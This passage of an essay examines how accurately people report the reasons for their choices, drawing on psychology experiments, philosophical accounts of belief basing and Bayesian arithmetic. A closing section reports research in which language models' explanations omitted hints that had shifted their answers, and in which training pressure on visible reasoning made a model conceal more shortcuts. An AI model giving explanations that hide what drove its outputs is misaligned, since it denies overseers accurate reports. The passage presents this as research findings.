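and k is .436, so people had stated a suitable rule at least as often as they knew the answer. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is very strong evidence that people can report a rule while they are following it. It does not show that they know how they came to think of it.

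Ericsson and Simon argued that many of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review asked for information that people had never attended to. For instance, a participant cannot remember why she behaved differently from people in another group, because she never compared herself with them. Ericsson and Simon also noticed that in Maier's two-cord experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned his hint, while those who said the idea had come all at once did not.

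This reply could excuse any mistake, since one can always say that the person had not attended to the real cause. Ericsson and Simon conceded that the studies in the review contained little evidence of what people had attended to. To test self-reports properly, researchers need evidence of the process other than the person's own words.

### Working out the process from a hundred choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, drew this evidence from long series of choices. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. In two, people chose between imaginary homes to rent. In the third, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

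Each person made 100 choices between two options. A table described both options by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. People had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it.

Morris and colleagues wanted to know how much weight each person gave to each attribute, and how she turned those weights into a choice. The textbook method is to multiply each attribute's value by its weight and add up the results. The researchers also considered three simpler heuristics. A person may go by a single attribute, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much.

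A small example shows how choices can reveal the method. Suppose Carla gives size a weight of .6, kitchen quality .4 and quiet .3, and has to choose between homes A and B, and then between homes C and D:

| Home | Size | Kitchen | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .8 | .4 | .3 |
| B | .3 | .6 | .7 |
| C | .5 | .5 | .1 |
| D | .4 | .4 | .9 |

By the textbook method, home A scores (.6 × .8) + (.4 × .4) + (.3 × .3) = .73. The same sum gives .63 for home B, so she picks A. Her other possible methods lead to different choices:

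| Carla's method | A or B? | C or D? |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | A (.73 against .63) | D (.67 against .53) |
| Go by size alone | A (.8 against .3) | C (.5 against .4) |
| Treat all three attributes as equal | B (1.6 against 1.5) | D (1.7 against 1.1) |
| Count only which home is better on each attribute | B (.7 against .6) | C (1.0 against .3) |

Each method produces a different pair of choices. But two choices are far too few to identify Carla's method, because nobody knows her weights in advance and she will not be perfectly consistent. Morris and colleagues used a computer to find the weights and method that best explained all 100 of each person's choices. Combinations of the heuristics give six possible methods, including the textbook one. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right heuristics for more than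 80 percent of them.

After the choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well a description of each heuristic matched what they had done. The attribute ratings can correlate highly with the weights estimated from people's choices and still contain real mistakes. Suppose Carla's choices point to weights of .6 for size, .4 for the kitchen and .3 for quiet, and she reports .9, .5 and .6. Her reported weights correlate with the estimated ones at .84. She is right that size mattered most, but she has exaggerated all three weights and wrongly put quiet above the kitchen.

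### How well people did

The observers in the table below saw another person's decisions and tried to work out how that person had made them.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
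| Observers' average correlation | .63 | not tested | .32 |
| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These are high correlations for research of this kind. Some were easy to achieve, because about half of the people choosing homes, and 15 percent of those choosing films, went by a single attribute. Someone who looked only at size could get a perfect score just by saying so. But the averages fell only slightly when the researchers left these people out. To check whether the rest had done well merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored, the researchers also counted only each person's three most important attributes. The average correlations were then .71 and .80 for homes, and .42 for films.

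People knew less about their method than about their weights, and many could say what they had relied on but not how they had combined it. They still did much better than chance, which would be about 17 percent correct with six possible methods, but more than half of the people in every study got at least one of the three heuristics wrong. Because the estimates contain some errors, even someone with perfect self-knowledge would not always have matched them, but the simulations suggest that this explains only a small part of the shortfall.

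Morris and colleagues also excluded people who failed comprehension questions, paid little attention or nearly always chose the option on the same side. These exclusions removed between 16 and 22 percent of participants, so the results describe people who took the task seriously.

The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The experts underestimated how well people know what matters to them in a choice. On average they predicted a correlation of .44 for the weights. Only three predicted .80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of .32. But the experts' prediction that 36 percent of people would name the whole method correctly was almost exactly right.

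### What outsiders could work out

The observers saw the same 100 pairs, with the same seven-second wait, and pressed the button for the option the chooser had picked in each. The researchers paid only the observers extra for accurate answers, but the choosers still did better, by .17 for homes and .25 for films.

Observers could also work out a good deal about someone's priorities for a home by watching her choose, with a correlation of .63. They did much worse with films, where the choosers' reports explained about five times as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' guesses did. The choosers' advantage in naming the whole method was smaller and less certain, and only narrowly reached statistical significance in both comparisons.

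The choosers therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's standard for introspection, but they may have had other private information. Carla might have known for years that she hates small homes. She could then use that knowledge to report correctly that size weighed heavily in her choices, without having observed herself making them.

Morris and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Observers who resembled their chooser in age, race and similar respects did no better than other observers, and choosers with more experience of picking homes or films were no more accurate than other choosers. The first result is weak evidence, because people of Carla's age may not share her dislike of small homes. The second is stronger, since someone who has chosen many homes should have more memories to draw on. A better test would change how people choose in a way they could not predict, and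 check whether their reports change too. Morris and colleagues propose doing this with subtle visual cues.

### Weaker results from shorter tests

Some recent measurements are less favourable. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), Cash and Oppenheimer asked people to choose 14 times among three imaginary high schools and then say how much each attribute, such as the graduation rate, had counted. Across four studies, the average correlation between these statements and the weights estimated from people's choices ranged from .34 to .54. Cash and Oppenheimer put the usual range in earlier research at .40 to .70. They concluded that people do not know particularly well what drives their choice of school, and that parents may look for the wrong information as a result.

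*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (2024) describes a similar test by the same two researchers, in which 239 people chose among homes and did so again a day or two later. The average correlation was .54 the first time and .53 the second.

These figures look much worse than those of Morris and colleagues, but the two teams calculated them differently. Suppose Dan and Eva both choose homes:

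| | Cost | Size | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan's estimated weights | .9 | .5 | .1 |
| Dan's reported weights | .7 | .5 | .1 |
| Eva's estimated weights | .7 | .5 | .1 |
| Eva's reported weights | .9 | .5 | .1 |

Morris and colleagues compared each person's nine reported weights with their nine estimated weights. Dan and Eva both score .98 on this measure because they know that cost mattered more to them than size, and size more than the garden. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and asked whether the people who gave it more weight also reported giving it more. Dan and Eva fail this test for cost, because the one who gave it more weight reported giving it less. People can score well on the first measure by knowing what nearly everyone knows, such as that cost matters more than a garden, so their scores need to be compared with those of observers. This shared knowledge doesn't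 raise scores on the second measure, which is harder to do well on.

Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of someone's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated what would have happened if people had followed exactly the same preferences on both days, and found that the two sets of estimates would still have correlated at only .75. People's reports on the two days correlated at .76. Two measures this unsteady cannot be expected to correlate with each other at more than about

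√(.75 × .76) = .75

even if people know their own weights perfectly. The observed .54 would then correspond to roughly .72 without the noise.

Another of Cash and Oppenheimer's results supports a more favourable view of self-reports. They used the weights people reported on the first day to predict the same people's choices on the second, and were right 82 percent of the time. Weights estimated from the first day's choices did hardly any better, at 84 percent. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

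Cash and Oppenheimer also argue that making more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards relying on a single attribute, which may not be how they normally choose. In the studies of homes, a large share of people relied on a single attribute, which fits this concern. Excluding them does not fully address it, because others may have simplified their choices to three or four attributes that were easy to remember.

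### Who knows their own mind

In the studies of homes and films, some people's reports matched their choices almost perfectly, while others' were less accurate than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether a long list of measures could explain the difference, including a reasoning test, an attention test and questionnaires about how much people reflect on themselves and how well they think they understand themselves. None of them predicted accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

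One reason may be that a single person's score is very imprecise. A correlation of .80 based on nine attributes is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .29 to .96, so some of the apparent differences between people must be chance, and chance differences cannot be predicted. But some people do seem to be more accurate than others, at least for a day or two. Cash and Oppenheimer measured the gap between each person's reported and estimated weights on both days, and the two gaps correlated at .59. Morris and colleagues suspect that the more accurate people attend more closely to their own thinking while they choose, but none of these studies measured that.

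### Biases, motives and illusions

People can know that they care about the size of a home without knowing that something irrelevant has swayed their judgment. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested whether 727 people could recognise the influence of 11 well-known biases on their own judgment. Participants completed a task designed to produce each bias and then said whether and how it had influenced them. Correlations between their reports and the actual influence ranged from .30 to .45, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate.

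The researchers published these results as a one-page conference abstract, and no full paper seems to have followed. The abstract names only three of the biases, and the conjunction fallacy is not one of them. The first is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. The second is the decoy effect, which the shop with three cameras illustrates. The third is the halo effect, which Nisbett and Wilson studied with the teacher's accent and whose influence their students denied.

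Correlations of this size show some awareness, but a correlation of .45 accounts for only about 20 percent of the variation in how much people were influenced. The abstract also mentions no observers who hadn't done the tasks. Such observers might have guessed that anchoring is strong and another effect weak, and such guesses alone could produce some agreement between reports and influences when researchers combine many tasks.

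Carlson and colleagues, in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, studied how well people know what they want. In five experiments with 2,191 people, they compared what participants said they wanted with the preferences revealed by their choices, only some of which affected other people. The reports agreed strongly with the choices and were more accurate than observers' guesses.

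In two of the experiments, Carlson and colleagues changed how much people cared about others, and people's reports changed accordingly. This is close to a direct test of whether reports track what drives choices, because the researchers changed one of those drivers. But the experiments don't show whether people knew what had changed their preferences. The students who changed their minds about busing knew their new opinion but not where it had come from.

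Carlson and colleagues found one consistent distortion. People whose motives did not match their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. If the minister with shares in a drinks company believed that politicians should ignore their own profits, she would be in this position and might misjudge her motive even in her own mind.

Even some optical illusions may be open to introspection, although psychologists usually assume that people have no access to the processes behind what they see. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, described three experiments at a conference in May 2026:

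- People glimpsed between 11 and 100 dots and estimated how many there were. They guessed too low, and when the researchers asked, they correctly said that they had.
- People adjusted a circle to match another one surrounded by larger or smaller circles, which change how big it looks. They were then able to say, better than chance, whether they had made it too big or too small.
- People watched a fish glide across a screen and vanish, and marked where they had last seen it. They tended to place it too far along its path, and had some idea of when they had done so.

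In the second and third experiments, people could tell one trial from another, which they could not have done from a general belief such as "I always guess too low". But the illusion with the circles is famous, and someone who has read about it could work out from the surrounding circles which way she had probably erred, and so be right about her error without having sensed it.

If people sensed these errors, they still made them. Tversky and Kahneman had compared the influence of resemblance to an illusion of size, and the new results suggest that a person might feel this influence and be able to report it, even if they fail to resist it fully.

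### Why the older experiments came out differently

Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied influences they expected people to miss, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Morris and colleagues showed people the relevant facts in a table, made them look at it for seven seconds, and told them to pay attention to how they chose. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that self-reports will be inaccurate in the first case and accurate in the second, so both sets of results can be correct.

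Repetition probably also made the self-reports more accurate. A person who chooses between homes 100 times can notice a pattern in her choices or settle on a rule and apply it deliberately, unlike a shopper who chooses one pair of stockings.

The older studies of weights also assumed that everyone used the textbook method, which only 40 percent of people did in the studies by Morris and colleagues. That assumption can make an accurate report look wrong. Suppose Carla goes only by size and says so, but the larger homes she saw also tended to have better kitchens. A researcher whose model spreads weight over several attributes may conclude that the kitchens influenced her too, without her noticing. With a model that allows for choosing by one attribute, the researcher could see that her report fits her choices.

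The new models explain every choice by the nine attributes plus random variation, so they cannot detect a position effect like the one in the stocking study. If Carla had a slight tendency to pick the home on the right, the model would treat it as noise, and nobody would ask her about it. She could get a perfect score for self-knowledge and still be unaware of this tendency. The models also assume that people used the same weights and method throughout. Morris and colleagues think that errors of this sort make people look less accurate than they are. That is probably true for the influences the researchers asked about, but it may not hold for others.

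### What this leaves open about Linda

Anna answered one probability question from a short description. She had no table of attributes, and nobody told her to watch how she decided. Her question also had a right answer, while choosing a home is a matter of taste. The high accuracy of self-reports about homes makes it harder to claim that people generally do not know how they choose, but it does not show whether Anna knew she had used resemblance.

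In Ericsson and Simon's model, a participant could have had the thought "Linda sounds like a feminist" in mind while choosing and could report it a moment later. But the participant may have had to infer that the thought affected her answer.

Researchers cannot tell from one answer how much someone relied on resemblance, because Anna would have picked the feminist bank teller whether she relied on it a little or a lot. They could adapt the method by giving people 100 sketches, each followed by two descriptions to choose between, and varying how closely each description resembled the sketch and how common such people are. They would use the choices to estimate how much each participant relied on resemblance, then ask the participant, and observers who had seen the same answers, to estimate it too.

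If participants were more accurate than the observers, that would be good evidence that people can know when they are judging by resemblance. It would be weaker evidence that Anna knew, because a participant might have noticed by the fiftieth sketch that she kept choosing whatever sounded most like the person, while Anna had only one chance to notice.

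## What a stated reason tells a listener

Few listeners can test Anna on 100 sketches. They usually hear one answer and one reason, and how much they can learn from the reason depends on what they want to know. A listener who wants to know whether Anna's answer is right needs a justification for it, while one who wants to know how she reached it needs a true account of her process.

### Whether the conclusion is true

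A listener who can follow a whole argument can judge it without knowing where it came from. Carla's equation proves that the ball costs 5 cents even if she guessed first, and a jury can check the argument of Lehrer's lawyer without knowing about the cards. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from.

Most everyday arguments are not proofs, though. They are selections of facts, and it matters how the speaker selected them. Suppose Sarah cannot visit the Brooklyn apartment and has to rely on what Martin tells her. There are ten equally important facts about it. If it is a good apartment, seven of them are in its favour, and if it is a bad one, four are. Martin mentions three facts, all favourable. If he picked them at random, the chance of this is

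- good apartment: 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 = .29
- bad apartment: 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8 = .03

His three facts would then be strong evidence that the apartment is good. But if he looked only for points in its favour, he could have found three true ones whether the apartment was good or bad, so his list does not help Sarah tell which it is.

How Martin searched matters here, and it is a separate question from why he prefers Brooklyn. He might prefer it because of exactly those three facts and still have ignored the other seven. Sarah can correct for a one-sided search without knowing his motives by asking what is wrong with the place.

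### When the speaker's process matters

Knowing how someone reached a conclusion helps a listener predict what she will conclude next. If Anna went by resemblance, she will probably make the same mistake about Bill the accountant. If she took "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, clearer wording might be enough to correct her, and a lesson on probability would not address her misreading. Likewise, a minister might vote to tax sugary drinks to protect children's health or to benefit her shares in a low-sugar drinks company. Either motive would explain her vote, but only the first gives her a reason to consider a tax on sugary cereals.

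How a decision was reached also matters to anyone looking for bias. Suppose Tim has more experience than Arya, but she has better qualifications. There is a decent argument for hiring either of them, and the argument for Tim is just as good when a biased panel member makes it. Arya still has a complaint if that panel member would have put qualifications first had Tim been the better qualified candidate. An employer who checks only whether each decision has a good justification can miss a bias that affects choices between close candidates.

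Finally, people often have to rely on arguments they cannot check. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that his scan shows he needs an operation. He can't read the scan, so he is relying on her judgment, and it matters a great deal whether she would have recommended the operation even if the scan had looked different. To decide whether her conclusion is true, he has to judge how she reached it.

### Weighing a reason as evidence

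A listener can treat the statement "I did it because of X" as a piece of evidence, like a footprint or a test result. It is evidence that X really was the reason to the extent that people say it more often when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

odds after hearing the reason = odds before × (chance of hearing it if true ÷ chance of hearing it if false)

Suppose the listener starts with even odds that a person acted because of X, a conventional reason that people give 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false. Hearing X multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which raises the probability that it is true from .50 to .60. Among 100 people who acted because of X and 100 who did not, 90 of the first group and 60 of the second would give X as their reason, so 90 of the 150 people who give it would be right.

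Now suppose people give an unusual reason 50 percent of the time when it is true and only 5 percent of the time when it is false. The ratio is 10, and the probability that the reason is true rises to .91.

| | Conventional reason | Unusual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing it if true | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of hearing it if false | 60% | 5% |
| Probability it is true, starting from .20 | .27 | .71 |
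| Starting from .50 | .60 | .91 |
| Starting from .80 | .86 | .98 |

These invented percentages illustrate what a listener needs to estimate. People with the unusual reason mention it only half the time, but hearing it is much better evidence because hardly anyone gives it falsely. This is why the colleague who admits he voted for the sugar tax to enrich himself is believable.

Even an odd or embarrassing reason can be weak evidence, because people choose their reasons partly for their audience. Among cynical friends, "I did it for the money" may be the conventional thing to say. An estimate of how likely someone would be to give a reason if it were false must therefore take the audience into account.

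A listener can learn more when a speaker leaves out a conventional reason than when she gives it. If 90 percent of people mention such a reason when it is true and 60 percent mention it when it is false, then 10 percent and 40 percent leave it out. Starting from even odds, the probability that it was the reason rises to .60 if the speaker mentions it, but changes more if she does not, falling to 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = .20. For example, if a minister explains a tax on sugary drinks without mentioning health, reporters have reason to doubt that health was the motive.

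Catching liars would help only modestly. Suppose that of the 60 percent who give the conventional reason falsely, a third are lying and the rest are confabulating. A perfect lie detector would remove the liars but leave the 40 percent who confabulate, so the probability that the reason is true would rise only from .60 to 90 ÷ (90 + 40) = .69.

Asking again does not help much either. If Anna gives three friends the same reason, it would be wrong to multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, because someone who has settled on a false explanation is likely to repeat it.

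Listeners should base the starting odds on whatever else they know, such as how people usually reach this kind of conclusion. They should estimate the two percentages partly from how accurate people are in similar situations. Someone explaining how she chose among homes after 100 choices should be believed more readily than someone explaining why she liked one pair of stockings.

The patient can use the same rule to decide how far to trust his surgeon's recommendation. If the operation would help half of all patients like him, he starts with a 50 percent chance of benefiting. A surgeon who goes by the scan recommends it to 90 percent of the patients it would help and 10 percent of the others, so her recommendation would raise his chance to 90 percent. A recommendation from a surgeon who recommends it to everyone would leave his chance at 50 percent.

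Both kinds of surgeon will say that they went by the scan. If this is a conventional reason with the percentages above, and he began with even odds, he should think there is a .60 chance that it is true. The chance of hearing the recommendation is then

- if the operation would help: (.60 × .90) + (.40 × 1) = .94
- if it would not: (.60 × .10) + (.40 × 1) = .46

His chance of benefiting is .94 ÷ (.94 + .46) = .67. His doubts about her process have more than halved the value of her advice, even though he has no criticism of her argument.

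### Whether a reason found later can become the basis

So far, a "true" reason has meant one that led the speaker to her conclusion. But she may be telling the listener why she holds it now, which can be a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who considers Pablo Neruda a great poet. At first he believes this because Neruda was a revolutionary and he thinks all great poets are revolutionaries. He later sees that this does not follow, since many revolutionaries are not poets. By then he has come to believe that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that everyone who wins it is a great poet, so he never stops believing that Neruda is great. If he now cites the prize, he is right about why he holds the belief. He would be wrong only if he said that this was how he acquired it.

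A rationalization can therefore become a person's actual reason for holding a belief. Carla may guess that the ball costs 5 cents, find the equation afterwards, and from then on believe her answer because of the equation.

Lehrer's lawyer is a harder case. He believes in his client's innocence because of the cards, and his sound argument does not help sustain that belief. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief could still be based on the argument.

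On the causal account, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason produces or sustains it, so the lawyer's belief rests on the cards alone. This account has to explain why some causes of a belief are not reasons for it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines a man who is so rattled at seeing a friend that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing her helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing it. Ru Ye's version of the account requires that the reason cause the belief because the person thinks the reason supports it. The man does not think that seeing a friend is evidence of pain.

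*Epistemic Reasons II* makes a related distinction with the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion causes groundless beliefs to pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. This distinction helps explain why psychologists and participants can misunderstand each other. If position did influence the shoppers' choice of stockings, it was a reason why they chose the pair on the right, but none of them would have regarded it as her reason.

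The causal account's main rival is the doxastic account, which holds that a belief rests on a reason if the person believes it is a good reason for holding that belief. Bondy and Carter defend a version of this account in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*. They argue that the lawyer examined the evidence, took it to support his belief in his client's innocence, and so inferred that the client was innocent. In their view, that is enough for the belief to rest on the evidence, whatever caused the belief.

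Bondy and Carter also offer a simpler case. A lawyer works for brain scientists who have altered her so that evidence about whether her client is guilty has no effect on what she believes about it. She reasons carefully, sees that the evidence shows he is innocent, and would let it influence her if she could. Bondy and Carter think that she has plainly drawn an inference from the evidence and that her belief appears justified. They do not claim that Lehrer's lawyer knows his client is innocent, because the lawyer could so easily have believed the opposite.

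The doxastic account seems to count too many reasons as the basis of a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ezekiel, who accepts whatever his cult leader says, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. On the doxastic account, even his belief that he had eggs for breakfast would then be based on his belief in God, which would be strange. Keith Korcz thinks a belief can be based on a reason through either a causal link or the right kind of belief about one's reasons. He replies that the latter must arise from the reason and the conclusion themselves, whereas Ezekiel got his from his leader.

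Another critic, Wallbridge, objects that the basis of a belief should explain why the person holds it, and that beliefs about reasons do this only when they accompany the real causes. Bondy and Carter answer that an explanation need not be causal.

Marshall Swain looked for a position between the two accounts. He proposed that a belief can also rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. If the lawyer would still have believed his client was innocent with the argument but without the cards, then his wish to see the man blamed for all eight murders would have been too weak to block the argument, and the argument would have caused the belief. On Swain's view, the lawyer's belief therefore rests on the argument.

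Joseph Tolliver replied with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. If she had not measured the length but still held both beliefs, her belief about the swing time would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's test would then imply that her measurement is based on the calculation she made from it. A defender of Swain could say that this changes the student's situation too much, since she would need to make a new inference.

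These philosophers mostly want to know what makes a belief justified. A listener who wants to predict what someone will believe next still needs to know what causes the person's current belief. If the evidence in the brain scientists' case turned out to be forged, the lawyer would go on believing in her client's innocence, because evidence can't affect that belief. Anyone who expected her to change her mind, having heard that her belief rested on the evidence, would be wrong.

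Bondy also lists an account on which the basis of a belief depends on what the person would say in its defence if asked. On that account, a sincere stated reason would usually name the basis more or less by definition, so a listener could not rely on it to learn what had produced the belief.

### Checking a reason without taking the speaker's word

A listener who needs to know what caused a judgment can look for evidence besides the speaker's account. To find out whether names influence hiring, an employer could ask several hundred recruiters to judge the same application, with Tim's name on half of the copies and Arya's on the other half. Suppose 60 percent recommend Tim and 45 percent recommend Arya. The copies are otherwise identical, so the name very probably explains the difference.

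Changing a suspected influence in this way is the best check on whether it matters, but it shows less about any one person. If Arya's name never helps an applicant, then 15 of every 60 recruiters who recommended Tim (25 percent) would have rejected the same application from Arya. Nobody can say which recruiters those are. If her name does help with some recruiters, the share is higher, because their preference for her offsets part of the bias against her in the overall results.

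The result also would not prove that the 15 recruiters were wrong to mention Tim's experience. They might have rejected Tim too if he had been less experienced, in which case the name and the experience both mattered. The employer can test this by changing the years of experience on the form. If the recommendations stay the same, experience did not have the effect the recruiters describe, at least over the range tested. The method works only for influences that someone has thought to test. An experiment on names will not reveal, for example, whether recruiters also favour whichever application they read first.

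With a single recruiter, the employer can check the reason he gave against his other decisions. The useful decisions are those where the rival explanations would lead to different choices. If the men who applied always had more experience than the women, a recruiter who favoured men would make the same choices as one who favoured experience, so the employer needs a case in which a woman had more experience.

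One such case can be stronger evidence than the stated reason. Suppose the recruiter says he goes by experience, and this conventional reason raises the employer's probability that he does from .50 to .60. A recruiter who goes by experience would choose the more experienced woman 80 percent of the time, and one who does not would choose her 40 percent of the time. If this recruiter chose her, the odds double from 1.5 to 3, and the probability rises to .75. If he chose the man, the odds fall from 1.5 to .5, and the probability drops to .33.

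A recruiter's decisions may be inconsistent with his stated reason even if that reason was real, because the woman may have been worse in some other way or he may have changed his mind about what the job needs. Consistent decisions can also mislead, because someone who has announced a reason may follow it afterwards to avoid looking like a hypocrite. Decisions the recruiter made before anyone asked for his reason are better evidence. Similarly, Dana's opinion of another customer who keeps the wrong change would reveal more if she gave it before keeping any herself.

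Asking people for their reasons during a task limits how much they can reconstruct later. A hospital could have its doctors write down the diagnosis they suspect, and why, before they see a test result. If a doctor later cites the result as her reason for a diagnosis she had already written down, the result can at most have confirmed it. If her notes mention a symptom before any diagnosis, she did not invent that reason to defend her conclusion.

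Notes of this kind show what she had in mind, but not what influenced her diagnosis. She might record five symptoms and be swayed by one of them, or by the patient's age, which she never wrote down. Having to give reasons may also lead her to choose a diagnosis that is easy to defend. The hospital could check for this effect by comparing her diagnoses with those of doctors who kept no notes.

An observer comparison instead measures how much the speaker's account adds to what an outsider could work out. Suppose the employer has used many decisions to estimate what each recruiter actually bases them on. If recruiters identify this correctly 70 percent of the time, and so do colleagues who have seen only their decisions, then asking the recruiters is no better than asking their colleagues. The recruiters are still usually right, and asking them may be cheaper. But where the decisions give colleagues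 little information, there is no evidence that the recruiters' own accounts would be any more accurate.

Observers can do little to check a speaker's stated reason without an independent estimate of how she reached her conclusion. If they agree with her, they may all be right, or they may all be relying on the same mistaken theory. If they disagree, she may know something they don't, or she may be confabulating.

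### The same checks on language models

Researchers have applied similar tests to AI language models. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added text that hinted at an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the hints shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, using random weights for attributes such as ceiling height. The models saw only example choices, yet the weights they reported correlated with the weights behind their new choices at .54 and .50. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about .75. The models could not have guessed random weights from common sense, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that they may have been retrieving a stored self-description rather than monitoring their decisions.

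In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that a model can learn to choose as intended before it can accurately report how it chooses. At one point in training, a model's choices matched the intended weights at .82, but its reports matched its choices at only .25. The match between its reports and choices later reached .83.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions of their own behaviour with other predictors of it. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of .24 with their behaviour. Their answers about AI agents in general predicted that behaviour about as well (.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (.35).

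Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.
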